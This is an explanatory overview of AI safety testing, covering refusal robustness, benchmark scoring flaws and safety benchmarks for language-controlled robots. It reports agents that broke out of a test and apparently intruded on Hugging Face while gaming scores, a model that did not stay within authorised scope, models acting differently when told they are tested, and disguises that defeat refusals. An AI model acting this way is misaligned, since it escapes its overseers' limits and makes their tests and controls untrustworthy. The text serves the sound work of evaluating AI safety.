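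The formula for robust image recognition, which requires the same output for every nearby input, works badly for deciding which requests a model should refuse. "How do I stop my dog from eating chocolate?" and "How do I get my neighbour's dog to eat chocolate?" share most of their words, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. A Polish translation of the second question shares almost no words with the English, and the model should still refuse it. The perturbation set must consist of changes that preserve the harmful purpose, and deciding which changes do so takes judgement.

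Models often comply with requests they had refused after such changes. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that modernised versions of its prompts lowered safety scores on average, especially for models that were already more compliant. Prompts in languages other than English slightly lowered most models' scores. The largest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while overall scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

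A model's resistance to one disguise is weak evidence that it will resist others. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 22 models they tested refused every request when they used a single role-play template, but no model had a perfect score when they averaged the results over three templates.

A model can have perfectly robust refusals by refusing everything, including harmless requests, just as a delivery robot can avoid hitting anyone by never moving. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety tests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests on two of the main tests tended to do worse on a test that rewards answering harmless ones, with correlations between −67 and −77 per cent. No single measure of safety summarised the results well, as one underlying factor explained 47 per cent of the variation,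 while three explained 77 per cent.

Some scoring methods even reward a fixed answer. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. About 52.7 per cent of the records are. The main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Always answering "unsafe" gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

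Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a test that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails. Among 18 models, the safest by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on a test of difficult science questions. The safety score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or was unable to complete them. If it was unable, a more capable successor that attempted harmful tasks just as often would be less safe.

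A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the extra caution applied only to some requests, statistical checks on the pattern of answers detected at least 80 per cent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. But these models were following a simple instruction, and a model that had learned to hide the difference might be harder to detect.

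### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent that can use a computer needs to respect limits on what it may access, as well as refuse harmful requests. Two events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that an agent can fail to show this restraint and still be capable. In an August technical report, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

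Both events can be interpreted as CoinRun on a larger scale, but other interpretations are possible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. If their training rewarded high scores and did not penalise breaking out of the test, the fault lay in the specification, and Amodei and colleagues would call it reward hacking. If the training taught them to respect limits but they did not do so in a new setting, it was a failure of robustness. A safety engineer might say that the test environment should have contained the agents in either case.

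On any of these readings, making an agent better at overcoming obstacles would not have helped. An agent has to work around broken links and missing files to finish ordinary tasks. Training that makes it more persistent with those obstacles could also make it more persistent with a firewall, unless the training teaches it which obstacles people put there on purpose.

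## How are safety and robustness tested in robots that follow ordinary language?

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model takes its instructions in ordinary words. Researchers have mostly tested the safety and robustness of such robots separately. In safety tests, they check whether the model recognises danger or measure the damage its robot does. In robustness tests, they change the robot's surroundings and count how many tasks it still completes. A few benchmarks from 2026 combine the two.

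### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The model controlling the arm receives the instruction, the current camera images and a reading of the arm's position. *VLSA* (2025) explains that the model first encodes the images and words as lists of numbers. It then combines the lists, which lets it connect the word "cup" with the right part of the picture, and decodes the result into a small movement. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the cup is on the shelf or time runs out.

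Some models choose each movement from a fixed set of small steps, much as a language model chooses its next word. With 256 positions across a range of 10 cm, for example, an arm could move in steps of about 0.4 mm. Other models generate a smooth path.

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. These recordings mostly show a robot doing what someone asked, so the model probably learns little from them about when to decline.

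### Instructions that are dangerous to carry out

A robot can avoid every collision and still do harm by carrying out an instruction correctly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the common-sense rules, too numerous to list, that prevent such harm. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A control barrier function that keeps the robot's arm clear of walls and people would not prevent either action.

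Designers could add a rule for each case, but an action that is unsafe in one setting may be harmless in another. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, it may be reasonable for a demolition robot to cut through a table leg with a chainsaw, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on what the robot is for and who is nearby, as well as on where its arm is.

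Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides the company's safeguards into semantic, physical and operational safety. Physical safety roughly corresponds to the older concern with collisions and other hazards close to the robot. Operational safety covers limits on how a particular robot may be used, such as the heaviest load it may lift. Google DeepMind compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover.

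If the same model checks instructions and detects people, both safeguards may fail when it doesn't detect a child. The company's robot models can stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but the company warns that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

### What ASIMOV asks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests semantic safety by asking a model questions. For the first version, Sermanet and colleagues had one model suggest a dangerous addition to an ordinary photograph, such as a small child next to the robot, and another model add it to the picture. The tested model then had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable in that scene. They based other questions on hospital injury reports. The highest-scoring model, which had been given a "constitution" (a list of rules in ordinary language), agreed with the reference answers 84.3 per cent of the time.

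Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. Human raters supplied the reference answers.

| Part | Items | What the model does | Scoring | Results, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenes | Names the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action | Share of correct choices | 92.3% on the injury for three leading models on average; 74% on the action's effect for the top models |
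| Video | 287 generated clips | Recognises danger and finds the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Share of correct choices; timing error | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of clips |
| Constraints | 164 images | Points to objects the robot may handle, given its stated limits | A violation if any point falls on a forbidden object | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

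The models were better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. The 74 per cent is still well above the 38 per cent a model would score by always answering that the action changes nothing. Video was harder than text, and GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average timing error was 0.75 seconds, long enough for a toddler walking at 1 m/s to get 75 cm closer to a stove.

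Training can reduce constraint violations. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots on just 200 more images, and its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the table, so the scores reflect performance in 2025.

ASIMOV-2.0 scores a model's answers, as refusal tests for language models do, and involves no robot movement. A model may correctly choose "increases risk" from a list and still fail to stop a robot arm in time. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that cover a longer sequence. Sermanet and colleagues note that manipulated instructions can also lead commercial robots controlled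 by language models to behave dangerously.

### Moving the camera and changing the words

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many models complete nearly all of them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten models, four of them versions of OpenVLA. The table gives the average drop in success, calculated from their results, and the success rates of two of the models.

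| What changes | Average drop, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% unchanged) | π0 (94.2% unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Arrangement of objects | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
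| Background | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT cope with changes of camera position. Without it, the model's success rate after such a change was only 16.8 per cent. Fei and colleagues also consistently found that pairs of changes reduced success more than independent effects would. For example, if one change cut success from 97 to 60 per cent and another cut it from 97 to 77, independent effects would leave about 48 per cent under both.

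The researchers found that changing the wording reduced success only slightly because the models were largely ignoring the words. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, and it fell substantially only on the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

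A model that ignores its instructions is perfectly robust to rewording, like the classifier that labels every picture "speed limit". To test understanding, researchers also need to change the wording in ways that should alter what the robot does. Ignoring instructions matters for safety too, because a robot that ignores the words "tomato sauce" may also ignore "not the knife".

Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, including 96.2 per cent with altered starting poses and 91.2 per cent with reworded instructions. Success under rewording doesn't show that the model follows the instruction; swapping an object would test that better. LIBERO-Plus also counts only completed tasks, so it records the same failure whether an arm stops harmlessly or sweeps a glass off the table.

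### Training under a cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for robots that find and pick up objects in simulated homes. They treated the task as a constrained decision problem, in which the model had to keep its score for unsafe acts under a limit. These acts included hitting a door, damaging fragile objects near the target and touching a lit stove. They set the limit at 20 per cent of the score for FLaRe, a method that trains a model only to complete tasks.

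In ordinary conditions, the combined cost of the three test tasks fell by 83.58 per cent, from 62.8 with FLaRe to 10.3, while success rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the homes. The limits in this table are 20 per cent of FLaRe's test costs, so they only approximate the limits used in training.

| Task | SafeVLA, unchanged | Colour | Lighting | Material | All three | Approximate limit | FLaRe, unchanged |
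|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.21 | 2.47 | 12.36 |
| Pick it up | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.42 | 7.08 |
| Find and pick up | 8.08 | 15.34 | 8.52 | 8.24 | 12.50 | 8.67 | 43.36 |

SafeVLA kept part of its safety gain when conditions changed. It met the approximate limit on every task in ordinary conditions but exceeded it in seven of the 12 changed ones. Its highest cost on each task across all conditions was still at least 64 per cent lower than FLaRe's in ordinary conditions. FLaRe has no results under the same changes, so we can't tell how much of SafeVLA's advantage remained. The changes affected only appearance, whereas changes to camera position and starting pose caused the largest drops in performance in LIBERO-Plus.

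Zhang and colleagues directly compared SafeVLA with FLaRe on tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions, which almost no robot could complete. SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20, and FLaRe's was 71.68. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while, then stop, while FLaRe kept colliding with things.

This training doesn't solve the problem of dangerous instructions. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their safety constraints apply throughout a task and don't depend on the robot's instructions. For example, a rule against knocking things over wouldn't stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

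*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A penalty on average cost can leave some violations or make a robot too cautious. The method estimates which situations the robot can still recover from, using the same mathematics as the game between a drone and the wind. The robot pursues its task where recovery is possible and focuses on returning to safety when it nears an unsafe state. Across five benchmarks, the method cut safety costs by 57 per cent on average. It also raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. These averages don't show how well the protection holds when the camera moves.

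### Harm in tasks that succeed

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to LIBERO and a set of simulated kitchens without changing the tasks. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on something with more than 200 newtons, moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm or tilts a held object by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

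Of the 18 models tested on LIBERO, 15 completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of those models' runs were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke at least one rule. More successful models weren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than an OpenVLA model, but only 72.0 per cent of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4 per cent for the OpenVLA model.

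These figures are not injury rates. The simulated scenes contain no people, and nudging a salt shaker 6 mm counts as a violation. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the severity of each violation:

severity = the smaller of 1 and (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit)

For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe value is 400. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. The safest model on LIBERO averaged 0.104 over all runs, with safe runs counted as 0. Since 18 per cent of its runs were unsafe, the average for those runs was about 0.58. This suggests that many violations were more than slight touches, though some may have been the arm colliding with itself, which always scores 1.

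In the method Fan and colleagues use, "robustness" means the margin by which a run meets a rule. A run can have a large margin even if no one has tested it under changed conditions.

### Results on physical robots

There is still little evidence about safety from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues ran SafeVLA on a two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They used separate software to estimate where objects were from the noisy camera images, so the test avoided much of the difficulty of real-world vision. In a pilot test on a small physical arm, Fan and colleagues labeled the runs from video and again found tasks that the robot completed unsafely. The spotlight experiments with red and blue balls also tested a real arm under changed conditions, but those tests counted correct pickups rather than harm.

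### What a high score leaves unknown

Two further benchmarks measure harm in simulation under changed conditions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) combines altered images with physical and semantic dangers and people close to the robot. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 base scenarios and 13 kinds of danger, including excessive force, contradictory instructions and hidden objects.

| Benchmark | Property measured | Changes applied | Is harm counted? |
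|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Correct judgements about danger | Varied scenes, but no systematic changes to each one | Only in the model's answers |
| EmbodiSafety | Understanding of hazards and safe decisions | Varied scenes | In the model's decisions |
| LIBERO-Plus | Completed tasks | Camera, starting pose, noise, objects, lighting, wording, background | No |
| Safety-CHORES, used for SafeVLA | Completed tasks and safety cost | Colour, lighting, material; impossible tasks | Yes |
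| SafeVLA-Bench | Completed tasks, safe runs and severity | None | Yes, through damage-related rules |
| LIBERO-Safety | Tasks completed safely | Altered images, moving scenes | Yes, as part of success |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | Completed tasks and safety cost | Lighting, viewpoint, hidden objects, misleading patches, unsafe or unclear instructions | Yes |

A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't show how much harm the robot caused, even in successful runs. A high share of safe runs on SafeVLA-Bench doesn't show whether the robot is useful, or whether it stays safe when someone moves the camera. A high ASIMOV score shows that a model can recognise danger in a question, but this may not affect the robot's actions if the part of the system that moves the arm ignores words, as OpenVLA-OFT largely did.

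Combining safety and robustness in one score can also hide the difference between them. LIBERO-Safety counts a run as successful only if it is safe, so its success rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that stops before finishing the task from one that hits someone. ForesightSafety-VLA instead sorts runs into four groups by whether the robot completed the task and whether it acted safely.

Suppose two robots each attempt 100 tasks after someone has moved the camera. The first completes 80 safely and stops harmlessly in the other 20. The second also completes 80, but breaks a safety rule in 30 of those and crashes in the 20 it fails. Both have a success rate of 80 per cent, although the first was safe in all 100 runs and the second in only 50.
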